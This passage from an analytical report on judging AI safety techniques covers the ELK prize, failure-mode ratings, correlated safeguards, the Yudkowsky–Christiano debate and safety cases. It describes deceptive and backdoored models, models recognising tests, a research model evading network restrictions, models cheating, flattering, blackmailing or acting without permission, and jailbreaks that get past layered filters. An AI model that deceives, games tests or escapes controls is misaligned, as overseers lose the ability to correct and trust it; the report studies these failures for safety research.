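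They played several rounds themselves. In one, a person operates the vault and labels the results, which covers tricks an onlooker would miss. The breaker answers that the reporter could simulate an unusually thorough onlooker. In another, AI assistants teach people more science, perhaps with the help of debate. The breaker answers that the vault's AI may have learned things the assistants could explain only with far more computing power than training it took. This counterexample applies even if debate works as its inventors hoped.

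In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the builder's role. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could earn at least $5,000 without solving the problem, if it handled every counterexample published so far and the breaker therefore needed a new one. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an idea that it hadn't considered and that was either especially promising or needed a new idea to break.

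The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, a total of $274,000. No proposal won the $50,000 prize. ARC had already considered most of the approaches, and the entries were more alike than it had expected. The main families of proposals made up about 90 per cent of the entries, and ARC published counterexamples to them. The table lists seven of these counterexamples and the form of objection each takes.

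| Proposal | Counterexample | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the AI's internal state | The reporter picks at random among the situations that fit the video | Gap |
| Reward answers that help another AI | The reporter hides a code in its answers | Gap |
| Penalise reporters that use many parts of the AI's internal state | Predicting what people will believe can take fewer parts than finding the truth | Gap |
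| Penalise answers that change abruptly | Nobody can say in general what counts as a small change in the AI's internal state | Missing part |
| Train in simulations where the truth is known | Nobody can build enough realistic simulations | Missing part |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger AIs | A stronger AI may begin to make predictions in an entirely new way | New situations |
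| Train on the verdicts of better and better judges | The reporter copies a judge slightly better than the best one in training, who can still be fooled | Outgrown |

The proposal about abrupt changes came from Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen showing the diamond in place, working twice as fast at each attempt. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but the tenth is too fast. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so an honest reporter describes them in almost the same way. But the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", so a penalty on sudden switches would count against it. However, the AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.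 An honest reporter would then have to make sudden switches too.

The six forms cover these counterexamples fairly well. ARC's standard way to find gaps was to imagine a model that aims only to do well on whatever measure the builder has written down. Cost appears in the rules, which allow a solution only a little more computing power than ordinary training. Blind spots are absent because all the counterexamples were thought experiments and nobody tested anything. ARC said that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

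Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since formalised the human simulator problem as a theorem. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. A model trained on these labels might learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These two models would differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

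Friedl and colleagues consider training methods that don't favour any one model over others that perform equally well in training. They prove that such a method may produce a model that copies its evaluator, even if the evaluator made no mistakes in training, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. If the evaluator's mistakes in training followed a pattern the model could learn, every fully capable model copies the evaluator. They write that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as Bengio's Scientist AI.

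The result for a perfect evaluator follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. The theorem shows that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty if the training has no preference among solutions. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and Anthropic's experiments with advice on ethical dilemmas suggest that good behaviour can sometimes generalise well beyond the training examples. ARC had already suspected that better data wouldn't be enough and that a solution would have to examine the model's internal structure. The theorem doesn't rule out such a solution.

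*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a forum post that recommends the game, warns against reading counterexamples as predictions. A breaker objects to a plan that fails if the agent seizes its reward channel, but would object just as much to a plan that relied on the agent seizing it. The post also describes a version in which the builder claims only that a method will probably work and can set aside unlikely counterexamples. A commenter complained that the game encourages researchers to abandon simple methods for contorted ones because of speculative dangers. For example, an agent rewarded in training for approaching a diamond may come to value either diamonds or reward, and experiments could help to find out which. The reply was that the builder is free to make this argument.

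### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

In October 2025, Dung and Mai rated seven techniques against seven failure modes. Three of the techniques have not yet appeared in this report. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor labels the training data for a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity in a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, developers train a new AI on the combined results, and the process repeats.

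Their failure modes are:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's goals.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat the protection.
- Spreading misconduct: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely, as with the model trained to write insecure code.
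- Evaluation: judging work is hardly easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: the model carries its safety training over to new situations in a dangerous way.

Dung and Mai's table and text disagree in places. The table rates iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The table leaves open whether Scientist AI would stay safe at very high capability, and the text concludes that it might not. For representation engineering, the table and the detailed discussion both list dangerous generalisation as a failure mode, but the concluding discussion says deception is the only one. The version of the table below follows the detailed discussion because it gives reasons for each rating. "Yes" means the technique is vulnerable.

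| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spreading misconduct | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
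| Scientist AI | yes | yes | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The choice of version affects the conclusions. Dung and Mai recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the techniques with the fewest failure modes, but on the ratings above, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering. Dung and Mai also suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. On these ratings they still do, but both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, the failure mode that the concluding discussion leaves out.

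Debate's rating on deception may also be too high. The rating relies on proofs that an honest debater can win, but Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate lists exploration hacking as an unsolved problem. If a deceptive system could use exploration hacking to protect itself from debate training, debate and representation engineering would share two weaknesses.

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and expect evidence to change it. Several of their failure modes match the six forms of objection. The safety tax falls under cost. Capability and evaluation fall under systems outgrowing their overseers, while deception, spreading misconduct and generalisation fall under behaviour in new situations. Collusion doesn't fit any of the six well, and it wasn't a main objection to any of the seven proposals, although debate and AI feedback both depend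 on one AI system checking another.

### When protections fail together

Dung and Mai compare techniques in this way because no single one is reliable enough for catastrophic risks. Safety engineers often compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. Nuclear plants, for example, have monitoring and emergency plans as well as reliable reactors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeal to this principle, called defence in depth.

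Suppose a developer has ten protections, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are fully correlated, so that the protections all fail together or not at all, the chance is 10 per cent and nine of the protections add nothing.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that a shared cause, such as a model that has learned to recognise tests, defeats every protection 5 per cent of the time. Each protection still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, and the remaining failures are independent. When the shared cause is absent, each protection fails with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. The chance that all n protections fail is then

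0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053ⁿ

| Number of protections | Independent | Shared cause 5% of the time | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% | 10% |

With the shared cause, the second protection nearly halves the risk, and the next eight hardly change it. The developer would do better to make the shared cause less likely. If it arose only 1 per cent of the time, two protections would fail together about 1.8 per cent of the time, less often than ten protections with the original shared cause. Dung and Mai therefore advise researchers to favour techniques that fail under different conditions, even if each is less reliable alone.

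They cite one experiment in which protections did fail together. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor that made them misbehave when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Human feedback, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training could together fail to remove it. All three train a model on its behaviour, so they may all miss behaviour that rarely appears in training. The layered safeguards on the strongest models of 2026 are more encouraging, since attackers have found them much harder to get past than earlier ones. But those layers guard against misuse by people, and a model with hidden goals of its own might defeat several of them at once.

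*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* proposes a simpler measure, the safety margin, which is the number of assumptions that can fail with at least one argument for safety still holding. For example, there might be three assumptions and three arguments, each of which needs a different pair of assumptions. One argument survives if any one assumption fails, but none survives if two fail, so the safety margin is one. This measure avoids guessing at probabilities, but it treats shaky and solid assumptions alike. As the post acknowledges, people can also inflate the margin by counting weak arguments.

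### Getting it right the first time

Some critics go further and argue that present methods will fail in almost any form. Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". He argues that once an AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone, its makers can't learn from a fatal mistake and try again. They must therefore do their training on weaker systems and rely on the results carrying over to a much more powerful one, where many new problems may appear at once. He adds that keeping to weak, safe systems doesn't help, because somebody else will build a dangerous one.

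Yudkowsky's main precedent is natural selection, which shaped humans only for reproductive success. People stayed close to that goal for a long time, then became far more capable and invented contraception. He concludes that when a system's abilities extend to new situations, its alignment won't extend as far.

He would accept a system with a less than even chance of killing a billion people if it did something important enough to prevent others from building a dangerous AI. He also expects that researchers would solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited attempts.

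In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts much of this, including that there is a danger of powerful AI deliberately disempowering humanity and that current work is inadequate. He disagrees about how soon the danger will arrive. He also thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want and watch the results. He would expect humans bred for friendliness to be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond present human abilities.

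Breeding is closer than natural selection to what developers do, but a breeder can see whether a dog bites. If a model behaves well only when it expects a test, its developer can't tell from good test results how it will behave otherwise. Natural selection is also a single precedent, and it involved no foresight that could have detected a problem.

Mechanize, an AI company with a commercial interest in the question, makes a different complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. Nobody can safely test the decisive attempt, but researchers can test some of the steps leading up to it. Yudkowsky accepts that they might produce some of the later problems early and study them, though he doubts that they would foresee every problem or that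 the fixes would last.

The evidence on that point is mixed. Models have flattered users, cheated on tests and resorted to blackmail in test scenarios while they were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and developers have learned from each case. This is better than the problems staying hidden until models are strong enough to cause one. But Lindsey concludes that alignment training often generalises poorly, which is close to what Yudkowsky expected.

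### Whether partial safety can do harm

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, argue that a safety measure can make matters worse by working for a while. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

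1. A serious failure, for instance one that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people without a certain safety measure, but would come later and kill 20,000 with it. If failure is certain either way, the measure doubles the deaths. If the measure could prevent failure for good, it saves lives on average when its chance of doing so is above 50 per cent. But if the later failure would kill 10 million, that chance would have to be above 99.9 per cent.

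Optimists expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that causing damage is much easier than achieving near-perfect control. Others hope to limit the harm when safety measures fail. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this could be reliable enough against very powerful AI, but they accept that some measures both help prevent failures and reduce their harm.

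The third way to answer the objection is to consider later failures as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but the police should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that later AI disasters may not be certain, and that a small early one might prompt precautions. This reply works only if people learn a good deal from small disasters, yet Cappelen and colleagues argue elsewhere that institutions may be too slow to apply such lessons.

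The first premise of Cappelen and colleagues is also open to dispute. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, criticises a related paper by Cappelen and others for failing to show that extremely powerful AI will come into destructive conflict with humanity. Forum readers of Cappelen and colleagues objected that the argument assumes its conclusion and leaves out a pause in AI development, the safety measure that Yudkowsky favours. A pause would stop development instead of helping it continue. Cappelen and colleagues do mention that people might choose not to build very powerful AI, and say that their argument might support a ban on some research. The argument is most persuasive against measures that reassure people enough to continue without making the next system any safer.

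In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai makes a similar argument that doesn't assume that failure is certain. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow the release of a system with a problem they can understand. Solving such a problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they don't understand. Dai concludes that making an obscure problem understandable is almost as good as solving it. He mentions Christiano's counterargument that work on the obvious problems may teach researchers what they need for the obscure ones.

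A commenter doubted that leaders would hold back even for obvious problems, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. But leaders do sometimes hold back, as when the US government briefly restricted Claude Fable 5 over a known jailbreak. This is roughly how Dai would expect a government to treat a problem it understands.

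## What a fair test of a safety technique would require

A government that holds back an AI system over a known problem has to judge how serious the problem is, which means judging the critics as well as the developers. Critics can argue badly even when the technique they attack is unsafe, and a few kinds of bad argument are common.

### Faults in criticism

Some objections can be made whatever the evidence. When a model passes a test of honesty, a critic can say that a deceptive model would have passed too. That is a good reason to distrust the test, but it isn't evidence that the model is deceptive. If honest and deceptive models are both certain to pass, someone who thought deception 20 per cent likely before the test should think it equally likely afterwards. The critic has to name something that would differ between honest and deceptive models, such as how they behave when they have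 no reason to expect a test.

Critics can also treat every surprise as bad news. In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky compared building powerful AI to building the first rocket. He said the builders are bound to be wrong about something, but it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. An alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent replied that Yudkowsky is a bystander predicting that the rocket will fail, so a mistake in his reasoning, unlike one in the builder's, makes success more likely.

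The reply is right about how evidence works. Suppose a critic puts the chance of disaster at 90 per cent and is examining an argument with an even chance of holding up. If the estimate would rise to 95 per cent when the argument holds up, it must fall to 85 per cent when the argument fails, because the two have to average 90.

Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often objects to one way of carrying out a project and then becomes pessimistic about the whole project. Future researchers will choose the details, so a critic should ask whether the problems with the strongest existing version would be hard to overcome as people learn more. For example, Yudkowsky's institute failed to find a formula for corrigibility. Christiano regards this as weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because society had put so little effort into the problem. Taylor's later repair of utility indifference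 partly supports his view.

It is also unfair to demand that one technique solve everything. Christiano points out that there can be several hopes, any one of which might be enough. If four techniques each have an independent 30 per cent chance of being enough, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one will be. A critic who shows that each will probably fail therefore hasn't shown that they will probably all fail. But if safety requires all four to work, the chance of success is below 1 per cent, and if they share a weakness, four may be little better than one. The critic should say which case applies.

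A counterexample shows that a technique can fail, but its importance depends on how often the situation it describes arises, as with the sign error in Carey's example. The builder and breaker game deliberately leaves out these probabilities, so it is good for finding flaws but unsuitable for estimating risk.

Analogies are similarly limited, because they can suggest where to look for a failure but can't show that it will happen. The researcher who replied to Yudkowsky argued that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from rocketry or computer security to be reliable. Very large neural networks turned out to generalise well to new data, although classical theory had led experts to expect that they would just memorise their training data. Generative adversarial networks, an early method of training AI to produce images, worked at the first attempt after less than a day's work, according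 to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow. Yudkowsky had assumed they were too finicky for that.

The reply then compared training an AI to bringing up a child, which would go badly if the parents adopted a security mindset. This comparison is no better as evidence, because parents can rely on a human nature that an AI may not share. Christiano suggested testing such intuitions by making competing predictions, which he offered to do. If the past 20 years support Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to predict new results better than people who don't share them.

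### When a failure cannot be undone

Critics have a strong answer to some of these complaints, which is that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. They therefore think a technique meant to prevent such mistakes should work even in the worst plausible case. Christiano accepts much of this reasoning. People usually solve technical problems by fixing what breaks, but he expects companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing may force them to solve it until it is too late. In 2022 he also thought no existing plan was very likely to work without major changes.

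Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about experiments. He accepts that people must get the decisive attempt right but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. He thinks Yudkowsky confuses the two claims.

Techniques whose failure would be irreversible should meet a stricter standard. Suppose a technique has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. If people can repair the damage, they can expect about one failure a century and will probably learn something from it. If a single failure is final, there is a 39 per cent chance of it happening within 50 years.

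The right standard also depends on whether anything is searching for flaws in the technique. The reply to Yudkowsky argued that a computer defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt. A training method that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time is much closer to a full solution, because nothing in the training is trying to make it fail. The distinction is fair if developers can recognise the remaining 1 per cent and try again. Otherwise, they may end up with a hostile system that searches for flaws in their other protections.

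The reply also pointed out that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself. This was a reasonable description of a chatbot in 2023, but it is less reassuring about agents trained to complete difficult tasks. Such an agent can search for gaps in its restrictions without having bad values, if getting through them helps with its task. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, a research model that OpenAI was training in September 2026 got around its network restrictions. It gained limited internet access by exploiting a mistake in how OpenAI had configured the system that looks up internet addresses.

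Christiano uses both standards. His research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thinks that much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier ones. The worst-case standard suits a technique that would be the only protection against an irreversible harm, or that must withstand an intelligent opponent. It also suits the early search for designs, when rejecting an idea loses only some research time. For failures that people can notice and repair, it makes more sense to ask how often they happen and how much damage they do. Those questions also make more sense when developers are deciding whether to add a technique to the ones they already have, because a technique that sometimes fails can still reduce risk.

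### How well experts judge proposals

Even with an agreed standard, someone has to decide whether a proposal meets it, and experts often disagree about AI safety research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to judge 135 research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for.

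Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Chance agreement would be about 50 per cent.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
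| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Only the judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards did clearly better than chance, and there were 65 of those. When Baig and colleagues also required the two scores to differ by at least two points, agreement rose to 83 per cent, but fewer than 20 judgements were left.

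The discussions showed that 17 per cent of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9 per cent because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. The largest group, 23 per cent, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Critics and defenders of feedback training also disagree about how well it generalises, and the study gives little reason to expect that more discussion will settle this.

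The AI models tested could not replace the experts. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a strong and confident preference, and estimated that other experts would share that preference 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60 per cent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Stronger models have appeared since. The score also measures agreement with an expert rather than whether the research would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

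All these figures concern research proposals. A finished technique comes with results, which should make it easier to judge, though how much easier depends on the kind of work. One philosopher who has written about automating alignment research divides the work by how people can check it. Some work produces a score, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which experts may interpret an experiment differently but can run another to find out who is right. He is fairly optimistic about judging both kinds, but less hopeful about conceptual work, such as an argument about what a superhuman system would want, which people can check only by thinking and arguing. Philosophers and futurists have a poor record of settling their disagreements this way.

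A commenter replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. He had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger, about 1 millisecond and about 10. He concluded that one team had instead measured how quickly the messenger leaves the gap between the cells. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. He also noted that people can usually check a reviewer's claim that a paper lacks an important idea, but not a claim that nothing is missing. A technique that has survived expert review may therefore still have a serious flaw.

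### What developers should show

No procedure will make experts agree, but developers can give them something more specific to disagree about. The seven proposals suggest eight requirements for anyone who claims that a technique makes AI safer:

1. State which harm the technique prevents, in which systems, and what an attacker or the AI itself is able to do. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a particular failure refutes the claim.
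2. List the assumptions and say roughly how likely each is to be false. A proof, for instance, can be trusted no further than the model of the world it relies on.
3. Let outsiders who know how the technique works try to defeat it. Inventors tend to test for the failures they have already thought of. In September 2026, testers adapted an attack to the project memory of Qoder, a coding tool, and got past its safeguards on 27 of 30 malicious requests.
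4. Compare the technique with the simplest alternative, including no protection at all. Some elaborate image defences did worse than the plain adversarial training they were meant to improve.
5. Measure the cost in money, time and lost performance, because developers are likely to abandon a protection that costs too much.
6. Provide a way to notice a failure and reverse it. If neither is possible, the technique has to meet the worst-case standard.
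7. Combine the technique with others that fail under different conditions. In 2025, researchers who attacked a set of layered filters one layer at a time succeeded in 71 per cent of catastrophic-risk scenarios, while conventional attacks never succeeded.
8. Test again whenever the system becomes more capable, since the earlier results came from a different system.

The fourth requirement also applies to tests of whole models. A model may fail to give weapon advice because its safeguards work or because it doesn't know the answer. Testers can tell these apart only by testing the model with and without its safeguards. In 2025, researchers who reviewed companies' safety reports found that most gave only one of the two results. If the model just doesn't know the answer, a more knowledgeable next version could give the advice.

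A safety technique's costs are easier to discuss once someone has measured them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use. A rival without monitoring could therefore run a similar model about 20 per cent more for the same money. That is a real disadvantage, but far smaller than the hundredfold increase that one of Yudkowsky's critics feared from some control schemes.

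A fast off-switch is not enough to reverse a failure. According to IT之家, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone has to give the order first. Under the rules Help Net Security described in August 2026, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. The responsible teams were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could do a lot in that hour, and stopping it wouldn't recover data it had already sent to someone else.

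Good evidence supports the last requirement, because newer models aren't always safer. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi recounts that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and more likely to proceed without asking the user's permission. Old flaws can also persist. In May 2026, testers found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

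Developers also need a rule for when to test again. InfoCom's Greek article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, to require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI would define these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering a new test. Developers should also test again when they give a model new tools or change how it reasons.

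### What critics should show

Critics should meet a comparable standard by describing how a technique would fail and what condition would trigger the failure. Armstrong did both when he worked out how an agent could build a helper without incurring a penalty. If a critic says only that a technique "won't scale", its inventors can't tell what to fix or test.

Critics should also say what would change their minds. Anthropic, for example, greatly reduced misbehaviour in one model by training it on advice about ethical dilemmas. A critic might suspect that the model had learned to recognise stories about ethical dilemmas, and predict that the improvement would disappear in long technical tasks where nobody mentions ethics. The critic could agree to drop the objection if the model misbehaved in fewer than 2 per cent of 1,000 such tasks. The technique's defenders should say in advance what result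 would make them abandon their claim.

One forum commenter proposed making such agreements public. Two experts who disagree, such as Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would choose an experiment for which they predicted different results. A team acceptable to both would run it, and the loser would concede publicly. Without such an agreement, both might claim that the result supported them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts later overstated the probabilities they had given to events that happened.

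### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer tests a system 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 4.9 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests, and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. If the system passes them all, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but can't claim a limit much lower than that. In general, n tests without a failure support a limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

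The last column of the table assumes that people send the system 100 million requests a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without a failure | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 100 |

A single failure in 3 million tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million. If the developer then fixed the fault, the count would have to start again, because the earlier tests were of a different system.

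Tests can also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 300 tests are 30 situations, each worded in ten ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a situation. The developer then has only 30 independent tests, and the limit is about 9.5 per cent.

Even 3 million independent tests would reveal little about how a technique would fare against an adaptive adversary. The calculation assumes that the inputs in real use resemble those in the tests, but an attacker picks inputs because they cause failures. If one attempt in 10,000 works, someone guessing at random has a 63 per cent chance of success within 10,000 attempts, and someone who learns from each attempt usually needs far fewer. Researchers who searched for weaknesses in some Go programs that play better than any human found a simple strategy that beats them consistently. A test made up of ordinary games would make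 the same programs look almost unbeatable.

The calculation also fails if the model can recognise a test, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. For both problems, it is more informative to know who tried to make the system fail, how long they spent, what access they had and whether they were still making progress when they stopped. FAR.AI has tried to provide this kind of information by estimating what an attack would cost.

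### Safety cases and minimum standards

Some organisations have begun to adopt parts of such a standard. A safety case lets a reviewer see which step of the argument is weakest. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for debate while working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Their sketch has been useful mainly as a list of what researchers still need to establish. It meets the second requirement unusually well, and they describe its gaps so openly that no one would mistake it for permission to deploy a system.

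OpenAI set out its first guidelines in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. The paper called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

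The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some details of guidelines that cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use the finished model. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. They would hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that it doesn't learn to disguise that reasoning. They would also keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions.

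By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its work and extended its reviews to later stages. It explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before its public release. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the systems that contain them. The company also relies on several layers of protection, after learning from an incident in July that isolating a model wasn't enough.

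This process does well on layered protection and repeated testing, and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will sometimes act on a bad result. It is weaker on outside testing, because OpenAI uses its own staff and models to look for flaws, and an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the decisions. InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify the company's perplexity figures either, because they come from its internal code.

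FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, launched alongside its leaderboard in July 2026, consists entirely of defences that AI developers already use in their products. A company that falls short can't claim that the missing defences are impossible or too expensive, because at least one competitor uses them. But meeting the standard shows only that a company does what some of its competitors do, and if they all overlook the same danger, they could all pass. A safety case addresses the harder question of whether the protections are enough for a particular system, but it also gives the company more room to persuade itself that they are.

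Companies may eventually agree on what counts as good evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to define such evidence and to set a minimum level of rigour for safeguards. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. Unless that body lets outsiders run adaptive tests and publish the results, the companies will be testing their own work, as the inventors of the image defences did.
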